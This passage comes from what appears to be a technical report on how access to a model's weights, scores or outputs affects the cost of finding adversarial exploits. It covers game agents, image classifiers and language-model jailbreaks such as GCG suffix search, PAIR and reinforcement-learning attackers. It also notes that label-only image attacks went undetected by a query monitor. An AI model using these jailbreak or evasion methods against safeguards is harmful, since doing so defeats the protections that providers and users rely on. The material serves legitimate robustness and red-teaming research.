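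A buyer of a closed Go program could use the same search if the program displayed its move probabilities. They would have to write their own training code and do without the checkpoints, but they might still be able to weaken the program by limiting its own search.

Someone who could only play KataGo online would have a much harder time finding an exploit. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, which at roughly a hundred moves per side required about 100 million moves by KataGo, not counting the positions the adversary examined in its search. A Go server also makes players start from the beginning and take turns, whereas A-MCTS has to jump to positions that may never occur in the game.

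The researchers did use KataGo's weights in a side experiment, where they started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint and trained it against the version that couldn't pass early. The adversary learned to create a standoff in one corner where whoever moves first loses their stones, and KataGo, unable to pass, had to move. This strategy failed against the unmodified program. The experiment shows that the starting weights can affect which exploit the training finds, but it was a single run and provides no evidence about search speed. After finding the cyclic exploit, the team also examined KataGo's activations and traced part of the misjudgement to a few channels in one layer. This analysis helped explain the failure but played no part in finding the exploit.

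An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and run the gray-box attack, so they would need at most 2,223 GPU-days to get the same adversary. How much less they could use is unknown.

### Beating simulated robots without seeing inside them

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had already found exploits with less access. Their victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete one-on-one at simple sports. The robots' weights were also public, but the attackers didn't use them or read any scores. Their adversary played a frozen victim repeatedly, without searching ahead, and a standard learning algorithm made the actions that led to wins more likely.

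In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or lost its way.

To test whether seeing the adversary was making the runner lose, the researchers hid the adversary's position from it. Hiding the opponent's position made the runner do worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but against the adversary it won 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning by finding body positions that made the runner's network produce bad actions, rather than by getting in the runner's way. Strange behaviour alone didn't explain the result, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game.

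Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million used to train the victims. This slightly understates the effort behind the attack, because the reported win rates come from the best of five training runs and the researchers had also tried about 100 settings of the learning algorithm. Even five full runs would still be a small fraction of the victim's training.

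The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses as soon as it falls over. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which was very effective against one victim, but ordinary opponents did better than it did against the other two. Victims with simpler, four-legged bodies were also harder to exploit than humanoid ones. The researchers think an adversary has more ways to mislead a victim that observes more joints.

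The robot experiments show that black-box access can be enough to find an exploit with little effort, at least against agents far weaker at their task than KataGo is at Go. The researchers tried only black-box access, so the experiments don't show whether reading the victim's scores or activations would have reduced that effort further.

### An attack on a private copy of AlphaZero

KataGo's training method is based on that of AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) attacked a private replica of AlphaZero. Their team included two of AlphaZero's original developers, so the work is an example of insiders looking for weaknesses in a closed system.

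In game theory, the best response to a fixed strategy is the reply that does better than any other. The victim's exploitability is u − v, where u is the average result of the best response against the victim and v is the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate the best response in Go, because the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Any opponent that beats the victim still gives a lower bound on its exploitability, but a failed attack doesn't establish any bound.

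The method resembles A-MCTS-S. It searches ahead, using the victim's network to supply the victim's moves, while the victim itself plays with 800 visits. At first, the attacker won only about 20% of games against the standard AlphaZero and 40% against a variant trained slightly differently. The variant was easier to exploit even though it was the stronger player, winning more than three quarters of its games against the standard AlphaZero.

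Timbers and colleagues then added a curriculum in which the victim's search started at 1 visit and increased in steps to 800. They report that this raised the attack's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. On either reading, a better training schedule made a weak attack strong without any change in the attackers' access. When two different attacks perform differently, then, the difference may not be due to access.

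Timbers and colleagues also attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player Texas hold'em. The move probabilities have an additional use in poker, because an attacker who knows how often the program would bet with each possible hand can work out from its bets which cards it probably holds. The new method won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. An older method that uses the same information had won about 520 to 760 against the original Slumbot. When the older method's designers made it play passively for the first two rounds of betting, it won about 4,000, so this one piece of poker knowledge made more difference than the new algorithm did.

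The paper also explains that an attacker with black-box access could train a network to imitate the victim and search with that, or estimate the victim's move probabilities by querying it many times in the same position and counting its answers. For a typical move, estimating the probability to within about two percentage points takes a couple of hundred queries, while a gray-box attacker needs one. The sampling search needs only a move drawn from those probabilities, so it could require fewer extra queries. The attacker would still need to be able to set up any position.

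### A direct comparison in simulated football

Casper and colleagues varied what the attacker could see while keeping the game, the victims and the training budget the same. They used Google Research Football, a video game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players.

The researchers first trained 20 victim agents for 50 million steps each, half against a scripted opponent and half against another learning agent. They then trained four kinds of adversary for 50 million steps. All four received observations of the pitch, and three also received information from the victim's network at every step of the game. The paper calls all three white-box, but one of them received only the outputs from the network, which is roughly what this report calls gray-box access.

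| Adversary | What it saw of the victim's network | Level of access | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Black-box | – |
| Action and value | The probability of each of 19 actions, and an estimate of how well the game was going | Gray-box | 0.00638 |
| Latent | Activations in the last layer | White-box | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of these | White-box | 0.00002 |

The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the extra information made no difference. All three values are low enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The two adversaries that saw the victim's activations did best. After 5 million steps they did as well as the control did after 50 million, so by this measure reading activations made the search ten times faster.

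The tests compared each adversary with the control, not with the other adversaries. They are therefore good evidence that access to some information from the victim's network helps, but weaker evidence that activations help more than output scores. The second comparison matters here because an attacker can see the activations of a downloaded model, but only the output scores of a service that reports them.

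It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from finding weaknesses faster. The adversaries received the extra information during matches as well as in training. An adversary that sees the probability of each possible action can roughly predict what the victim will do next. The victim's activations also contain a summary of the pitch, which could save a new network from having to learn to interpret the images. Another agent's activations might have provided some of the same benefit. Training an adversary with the extra information and then testing it without that information would help to separate these effects.

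The researchers also did not require the adversary to pass anything like the amateur test in Go. They counted any opponent that was good at making the victim fail. The victims were fairly weak and had trained for no longer than their attackers, so some of the adversaries may just have become better at football than the victims. KataGo is a much harder target, and its attackers already had scores and a search that could plan ahead. The football results therefore don't imply that reading KataGo's activations would have cut the attack's compute tenfold, from 2,223 GPU-days to 222.

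The advantage was smaller in the paper's other main experiment, in which adversaries tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce offensive text. Those that could read its activations learned faster, but the others had caught up by the end of training. Both kinds, including the "black-box" ones, could also alter the activations directly, which no outside user can do. Casper and colleagues call these gains modest and note that such attacks can take a great many steps even when they are ten times faster.

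### Why these attacks don't use gradients

None of the football adversaries used gradients from the victim. Gradients help an attacker choose a change to the victim's input, but a football adversary can't change that input directly. It can only run or kick the ball, and the simulator then works out what the victim sees. The simulator gives no gradient linking the adversary's action to the victim's next input, let alone to a goal scored several minutes later, so the adversary has to learn by trial and error.

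Gradients are far more useful to an attacker who can tamper with what the agent sees. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play four Atari video games and then altered the screen images they received. For each image, they computed the gradient with respect to every pixel and changed each pixel slightly to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The attack takes one gradient calculation per image and no training. In many cases the agent's score fell by half or more, even when the change was so small that saving the picture in an ordinary image format would have erased it.

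The researchers also tried the attack without the victim's weights, using gradients from another agent they had trained on the same game. This did less damage, and even less when the other agent had been trained with a different algorithm. However, for most games, an attack that changed a few pixels by a large amount worked nearly as well with another agent's gradients as with the victim's own. The comparison measures how much harm each attack did, not how long it took to find. The attackers without the weights also sent no queries to the victim, so they had less access than a black-box attacker normally has.

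How realistic it is for an attacker to alter an agent's input directly depends on the setting. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to an attack that got KataGo to play badly by adding two stones to the board. The altered position implied that KataGo had chosen a poor move on its previous turn, and an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves could make it resign instead.

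### Closed agents that people beat by playing them

OpenAI Five was a closed agent for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it, in an event called the Arena, to see whether unusual play could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games over four days, and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

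Players in OpenAI Arena had black-box access to the bots. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, so every team faced the same fixed opponent.

The bot's win rate is less impressive than it looks, because humans abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, some before play had started. Without those games, the humans won about 1% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team had 10 of the humans' 42 wins. The gaming site ONE Esports describes these as a streak of ten, each won by split-pushing, a tactic in which a team spreads out and attacks in several places at once.

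The team's ten straight wins probably came from an exploit. A team exactly as good as OpenAI Five would win ten games in a row about once in a thousand attempts. OG, the world champions, had just lost to it twice, so without an exploit, an unknown team would have to be much better at Dota than OG. The tactic also fits a remark in The Wire, after OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018, that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up. If that habit survived the next eight months of training, anyone could have noticed it by watching the games.

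Teams played an average of just over two games each, so most had little chance to look for a weakness. GamesBeat reports that all the public games together came to 10.7 years of play, about as much as OpenAI Five generated every 12 minutes when training against itself. The players who beat it were highly ranked, so this was a small number of queries by people who knew the game very well. A 99.4% win rate against such a brief search is weak evidence of how OpenAI Five would have done against a trained adversary with a copy of it.

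The evidence on AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, is thinner. OpenAI (2019) mentions that both AlphaStar and its own agent had beaten good professionals in private and then lost live matches to professionals. Such a loss might come from an exploit or from a strong opponent having a good day. Without repeated wins by the same method, there is no way to tell which.

One team found a way to beat OpenAI Five in a long weekend with no inside knowledge, while years of ordinary use had not turned up the cyclic exploit in KataGo. This is probably because the tactic that beat OpenAI Five, split-pushing, is a normal one that good Dota players would try anyway, whereas Go players normally have no reason to make an opponent form a ring of stones. People who play a closed agent can find weaknesses that lie near normal play, possibly in very few games. Stranger weaknesses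 seem to require a program that can lose thousands of games while it searches, and the Arena was open too briefly for anyone to try that.

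## How much access speeds the search: vision models

An attacker can set every pixel in an image classifier's input, so gradients help far more than they do in simulated football. Researchers have also measured how many more attempts an attacker needs with gray-box access, which most of their papers call "black-box", than with white-box access.

### Attacking with gradients

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimisation problem:

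maximise L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change and L is the loss. The bound ε keeps the change small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.05 lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and a bound of 0.01 lets it change by up to two or three.

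The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

1. The attacker computes the gradient ∇L, which has one entry for every value in the picture. A positive entry means that raising the value raises the loss.
2. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, and the attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction.
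3. The projection Π moves any value that has gone past the bound back to it.

With a step of 0.01 and a bound of 0.05, a value can reach its limit in five steps. A cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a low one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but reached similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher maxima, which is why later papers use PGD as the white-box benchmark.

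### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate the gradient of the loss. They can raise one input value slightly, query the model again and calculate the new loss from the probability of the correct class, then repeat this for every other value. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 268,204 queries, including one for the unaltered picture, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) point out in *Prior Convictions*. Twenty PGD steps would take more than five million.

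Optimisation theory suggests that a penalty of this size could be unavoidable. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied how quickly an algorithm can find the lowest point of a convex (bowl-shaped) function of d variables when each measurement includes some randomness. A method that uses gradients needs on the order of 1/η² steps to get within η of the lowest value, while one that uses only the function's value at two points per step needs on the order of d/η². They proved that, in the worst case, no method limited to those two values per step can improve on d/η² by more than constant or logarithmic factors. For the picture above, d is 268,203.

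The theorem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers, because a neural network's loss isn't convex. Photographs may also be much easier to attack than the worst case, and the attacker only needs to raise the loss enough to change the label, not maximize it.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, replaced the value-by-value test with random probes, a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a pattern of random noise u covering the whole picture, then queries the model twice, once with a little of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two losses measures the slope in the direction of u. After n patterns, the estimated gradient is:

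ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The constant σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the loss get positive weight in the estimate ĝ, and those that lower it get negative weight. The attacker then uses ĝ in the PGD update in place of the true gradient. With about a hundred patterns the estimate is very rough, but it takes only about two hundred queries instead of 268,204.

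### From 1,660 queries to 197

Many of these papers attack Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. In the standard test, the attacker must make the network give any wrong label, with a bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reports that NES fooled the network on 80.3% of pictures and took 1,660 queries on average when it worked.

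*Prior Convictions* explains why such rough estimates are good enough. Its authors ran the one-step attack with the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and a coin flip for the rest, and still fooled the network on more than 60% of pictures. (Since half the coin flips come out right, about 60% of all the signs were correct.)

They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. An attacker can do better by using two facts about gradients. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so one query can test a whole tile of pixels. The gradient also changes little from one step to the next, so the previous estimate is a good starting point. Their Bandits attack, which uses both facts, needed two to four times fewer queries than NES and failed two to five times less often.

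Moon and colleagues searched without estimating gradients. They noticed that PGD usually pushes nearly every pixel value to its limit, so the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. Their search begins with 192 large square blocks across the three colour channels. It switches a block's direction when this raises the loss. If the picture still hasn't fooled the network, the search divides each block into four and continues. The attack took 722 queries on average and succeeded on 98.5% of pictures.

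Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, got the average down to 197 with a random search:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes, each at the upper or lower limit in each colour.
2. Choose a square at a random position and push each of its colours to the upper or lower limit.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if the correct class has lost ground to its nearest rival, and otherwise discard it.
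4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The squares suit these networks, which process images with small square filters that slide across the picture. On another network, ResNet-50, the attack averaged 73 queries with squares, but 339 when the researchers scattered the altered pixels at random. On a third, VGG, the median was one query, so the stripes alone usually fooled it. The attackers thus made up for some of the missing gradient information with textbook knowledge of how image classifiers work.

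The number of values in a picture is a poor predictor of how many queries an attack needs. Ilyas and colleagues' 2017 experiments with NES also covered CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. ImageNet pictures at Inception's size have 87 times as many values, but making the model give a particular wrong label took only about five times as many queries, an average of 24,780 instead of 4,910. The two experiments used different networks, so the fivefold ratio is rough.

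### Comparing steps with queries

Moon and colleagues report 20 steps for PGD, but they fixed that number in advance, so it doesn't show how many steps PGD needed. In *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) stopped PGD as soon as it succeeded, which took 5.62 steps on average on Inception v3 at the same bound. A refinement that also accounts for how the model's probabilities respond to changes in the picture needed 2.20 steps.

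A PGD step also takes more computation than a query, which passes the picture forward through the network once. To get a gradient, the attacker also has to work backwards from the loss to the pixels, which takes about as long again or somewhat longer. If one PGD step takes as much computation as two or three queries, Square Attack's 197 queries take roughly 12 to 18 times the computation of a PGD attack that stops when it succeeds. For someone running their own copy of the model, the difference is a few seconds at most.

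Averages can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. A weak attack succeeds quickly on the easy pictures and fails on the hard ones, which then drop out of its average. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example from a test that limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each value. On Inception v3, a rival attack, SimBA, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the pictures and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the pictures where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

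Counting the failures gives a fairer comparison. The last column below assumes that every failed attack used all 10,000 queries.

| Attack on Inception v3, bound 0.05 | Pictures fooled | Average over successes | Average over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 99.9% | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 queries | about 3,300 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 queries | about 1,490 |
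| Block search (Moon and colleagues) | 98.5% | 722 queries | about 860 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 queries | about 230 |

The Square Attack figures come from a smaller sample of pictures and a different copy of the network. Even so, better methods cut the number of queries a gray-box attacker needs by more than a factor of ten within about two years, without any change in access. A 2018 estimate of how much access to the weights helps would therefore have been much too high.

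Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their own gray-box attack took 131 queries on CIFAR-10 and 523 on MNIST, while PGD took 4.21 and 4.88 steps, respectively. These figures understate the value of gradients, because the gray-box attacks could change each pixel by twice as much as PGD could.

### Smaller changes need better information

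A bound of 0.05 is generous. When Moon and colleagues tightened it, PGD hardly suffered but their own attack did:

| Bound | Pictures fooled by PGD | Pictures fooled by block search | Block search, average over successes | Block search, average over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 722 queries | about 860 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 1,129 queries | about 1,490 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 2,141 queries | about 3,610 |

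The block search used about 43 queries for each PGD step at a bound of 0.05 and about 180 at 0.01. NES did much worse, fooling the model on only 48.2% of pictures at the tightest bound. Tighter bounds are probably harder because a tiny change has to push nearly every pixel in the right direction, while a large change can work even if it is poorly aimed. Some of the failures might have succeeded with more than 10,000 queries, so the 81.3% success rate applies only to that budget.

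Other demands on the attack can also increase the number of queries it needs. In a 2017 paper, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make pictures that still produced a chosen wrong label when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Each picture took an average of 3.78 million queries, even though the bound was 0.1. They made only ten and ran no white-box attack for comparison, but the result shows that a harder goal can take far more than a few hundred queries.

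### Models trained to resist attack

All the networks discussed so far had ordinary training. In adversarial training, developers run PGD on the training pictures and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way. It classified 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and more than 64% under attacks by people who lacked its weights. Those attackers developed their altered pictures on other models, without querying the target.

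Two years later, Moon and colleagues attacked a model from the same laboratory using its scores, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels. PGD fooled the model on 47.2% of the pictures it normally got right, and the block search fooled it on 48.0%. The block search took an average of 1,261 queries when it succeeded, compared with 20 steps for PGD. Access to the weights therefore still saved effort but didn't let the attacker fool the model on more pictures. PGD ran only once per picture, so a more persistent white-box attacker might have done slightly better.

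Square Attack came similarly close on MNIST. Against Mądry and colleagues' model, the best white-box attack then known left 88.13% of pictures correctly classified, and Square Attack left 88.25%. On another adversarially trained model, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the previous best attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 50 attempts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per picture. That many queries is reasonable for testing a model on one's own machine but expensive against a paid service.

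More recent defences also resist attackers who don't have the weights. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tried 13 such attacks on ImageNet models, with changes limited to 4 brightness levels. Even simple adversarial training stopped most of them. The success rate of one of the strongest, which develops its pictures on a surrogate, fell from 87.39% to 2.17%. In these tests, defences tuned to withstand white-box attacks also resisted black-box ones, so a developer who trains against PGD is protected against both kinds of attacker. Most published query counts, including the 197 for Square Attack on Inception v3, come from undefended models and are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a well-defended model would need.

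### When gradients mislead

Some defences make a model look secure by spoiling its gradients. For example, if a model rounds pixel values before classifying a picture, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The model's mistakes are still there, but PGD has no gradient to guide it to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on this effect, and the paper introduced ways around it.

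Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST model trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Their attacks instead limited the overall size of the change, which allows large changes to a few pixels. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. One run of PGD left it at 69.2%, and 100 runs from different starting points brought it down to 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack, using at most 10,000 queries, reduced it to 2.4%.

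Other gray-box attacks did much worse than Square Attack on the same model. Bandits left 32.4% of pictures correctly classified, SimBA 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%. Less access was therefore not an advantage in itself. Square Attack did well because its large random changes don't depend on the slope of the loss around the current picture.

PGD can sometimes match Square Attack if it is run many times. On another MNIST model with misleading gradients, one run of PGD left a robust accuracy of 62.4%, but 10,000 runs reduced it to 4.1%, slightly below the 6.1% that Square Attack reached in one run. An attacker with the weights can avoid the extra runs by also using Square Attack, or by finding what makes the gradients misleading and designing an attack that avoids the problem. Misleading gradients are more dangerous for a developer who tests a model only with PGD, sees a good result and releases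 it. AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, therefore includes Square Attack alongside gradient methods.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Hiding the scores slows an attacker's search much more than hiding the weights does. A score changes a little with every change to the picture, but an attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from most small changes, because the label stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary between two classes.

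In 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, making Inception v3 give a chosen wrong label took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, 49,624 with only the top label's score, and 2.7 million with labels alone. For the label-only attack, they started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original, keeping the wrong label throughout. At each stage they added random noise many times and counted how often the model still gave the wrong label. They used this count in place of a score, but each count took many queries. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 and the median full-score attack about $28.

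Later attacks get more information out of each label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RayS, which resembles the block search. The attacker starts with a pattern that pushes every value the same way, and finds how strong it must be to change the label by repeated halving, with one query per halving. The attacker then reverses the pattern in one block of the picture and keeps the reversal if a weaker pattern now changes the label. As the blocks get smaller, the required change shrinks until it fits within the bound. A newer version, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two candidate patterns directly instead of precisely measuring the strength each one needs.

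Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of search can eventually match the white-box one-step attack. By their formula, an attacker trying patterns blindly on a small CIFAR-10 picture would need about 15 trillion of them for an even chance of finding one with a correlation of just 0.1 with the true gradient. Working in blocks avoids most of those trials. Their own attack reduces the number further by basing the first pattern on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. They also report that Blacklight, a monitor that looks for streams of nearly identical pictures, detected none of their attacks. If that holds in practice, a provider can't count on noticing a label-only attack just because it needs many queries.

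Attacks that see only a model's labels still need thousands of queries, while the best attacks that read its scores need only dozens, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). The number a label-only attack needs depends partly on how subtle the change to the image must be. In tests on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that an attack called SurFree found changes with a median size of 9.3 on a budget of 1,000 and 2.5 on a budget of 15,000. (The budget counts some queries double, on the assumption that they are riskier or more expensive for the attacker.) These recent papers mostly compare attacks that have the same access, so they don't provide a new measurement of how much access to the weights speeds the search.

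A provider can also leave the scores visible but make them less useful. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying a model's raw scores by a random factor, which leaves the top label unchanged but makes it hard to tell whether a change to the picture helped. Duchi and colleagues' theory suggests this could work because, if the randomness changes between queries, the attacker can't compare two points under the same randomness. The worst-case number of queries then grows with at least the square of the number of values being adjusted, instead of in proportion to it.

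Even ordinary processing can hinder an attacker. Djilani and colleagues cite a study of services that alter pictures before classifying them, which found that attacks were about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored this step. This loss disappeared once the attacker accounted for the processing. Someone with a downloaded model can skip the step by feeding pictures straight into the network, and can also read the original scores.

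## How much access speeds the search: language models

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, so they can use gradients only to pick promising replacement tokens to test. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Nasr and colleagues concluded in 2025 that gradient attacks on text were still unreliable. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents write new gradient attacks, and the best of these beat every published method they tested.

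Most experiments on language models compare attacks that differ in method as well as access, so they rarely show how much of an attack's success comes from having the weights.

### Why a gradient only suggests changes

A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can read and write. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues represent each token in a prompt as a row of numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token present and 0 for the rest. The model's output depends smoothly on these numbers, so an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for them. The attacker can use the gradient to predict which other tokens would help the attack most if the row were shifted slightly towards them.

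But a prompt can't contain 99% of one token and 1% of another. The attacker has to swap the whole token, and a prediction based on a tiny change may be wrong for a large one. PGD can take many small steps on an image and adjust its direction after each, but an attacker working on text has to run the model on each promising swap to learn the swap's actual effect.

With Llama 2's vocabulary, a 20-token string has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and there are about 10⁹⁰ different strings of that length. The gradient is useful because one calculation gives a rough ranking of all 640,000 swaps.

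Some methods let the prompt take values between real tokens during the search and convert it to real tokens later. The converted prompt may have no effect, even if the in-between version worked perfectly. Zou and colleagues tried two such methods, PEZ and GBDA, on the open model Vicuna, and neither ever made it produce the exact target text.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues' own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix to it. It aims only at the opening of the model's answer, because a model that begins by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. The attacker chooses an opening and looks for the suffix that makes it most likely:

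minimise L(x) = − Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen opening. The model gives each of these tokens a probability p, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss L is zero if the model is certain to produce the opening, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. Each step of the search has four parts:

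1. The attacker computes the gradient at every position in the suffix and lists the replacements with the best predicted effect.
2. They draw a batch of single-token swaps at random from these lists.
3. They run the model on each altered prompt to measure its actual loss.
4. They keep the swap with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Searching for a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 trial swaps each, which gives the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier. Panfilov and colleagues count working backwards through a model as twice the computation of running it forwards, so one gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations. That is less than 1% of the computation in a step with 512 trials. The rest is trial and error, which an attacker with gray-box access could also do if the system let them read the probability of the chosen opening, though they would lack the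 list of promising swaps that the gradient provides.

With the same access, a small change in how a search uses its list of candidate swaps can make a large difference. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same gradient as GCG and can test the same number of swaps, but it picks one position in the suffix beforehand and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads its trials over all the positions. In Zou and colleagues' test on Vicuna, AutoPrompt produced the exact target text 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

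GCG can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. The attacker starts with a single request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on all those so far, choosing swaps by the total loss across those requests. Each trial has to run once for every request, so with ten requests, 512 trials become 5,120 evaluations per step. The attacker can also add up losses over several models.

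### Searching with scores alone

In random search, the attacker changes part of a suffix at random instead of using the list, and keeps the change if the victim's scores improve. Maksym Andriushchenko and Francesco Croce, two of the designers of Square Attack, helped bring this approach to jailbreaks in 2024. As Panfilov and colleagues describe it, the original attack tracks the probability of a single token, the first word of an agreeable answer. It also places the request inside a carefully written prompt and starts from suffixes chosen for particular models.

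Score access can be enough for a fast search. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a closed commercial model that answers fixed questions about a document by returning a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They call this black-box access, but it is gray-box in the terms used here. The search keeps the 16 best suffixes found so far, makes 64 altered versions of them with simple word edits, and queries Jev with each one.

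A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes. It reversed Jev's correct answer in 58 of 180 cases, while standard prompt injections changed none of the correct answers in 10,240 tests. The method suits Jev, which answers in about 0.3 seconds, because using a slower language model to write each candidate would slow the search. Outsiders don't have Jev's weights, so nobody can say how much faster a gradient attack would have been.

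### Searching with the model's replies

Other attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, the best-known of these, the second model proposes a prompt, reads the target model's reply and writes a revised version. PAIR needs only black-box access and was presented as working within twenty queries. The attacker also has to run the second model, so the query count leaves out part of the computation.

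Reinforcement learning also trains the model that writes the prompts. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model gets five tries per session, with feedback after each. Training then makes it more likely to propose the kinds of prompt that scored well. They describe the method as particularly appealing when an attacker sees only outputs. But their score included the probability that the victim model assigned to the target text, so these attacks had gray-box access.

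In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller attacker, with about 600,000 adjustable weights, that replaces a few tokens in a prompt. In six tests on text-generating models, it always used fewer queries than PAIR, and it was more effective in four. The query counts exclude those made during training. To save money, the researchers trained the attacker against an open safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, instead of the victims. An attack can therefore benefit from an open release even if it never computes a gradient.

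Hiding the scores seems to protect a language model less than it protects an image classifier, because a written reply contains much more information than a label. The reply may show that the model misinterpreted the request, complied with part of it or identified it as a trick.

Nasr and colleagues designed their search around this difference. They point out that the search would have been guesswork with only a record of success or failure, and they didn't find token probabilities useful either. Instead, one model reads the victim's output and rates each attempt from 1 to 10, which substitutes for the scores that the victim doesn't provide. Another model uses the ratings and the output to write new candidates.

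### Comparing attacks on the same open models

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran five kinds of jailbreak against ten open models with the same safety instructions and measured the computation each attack used. The table gives success rates for the original attacks.

| Attack | What guides the search | Average of ten models | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
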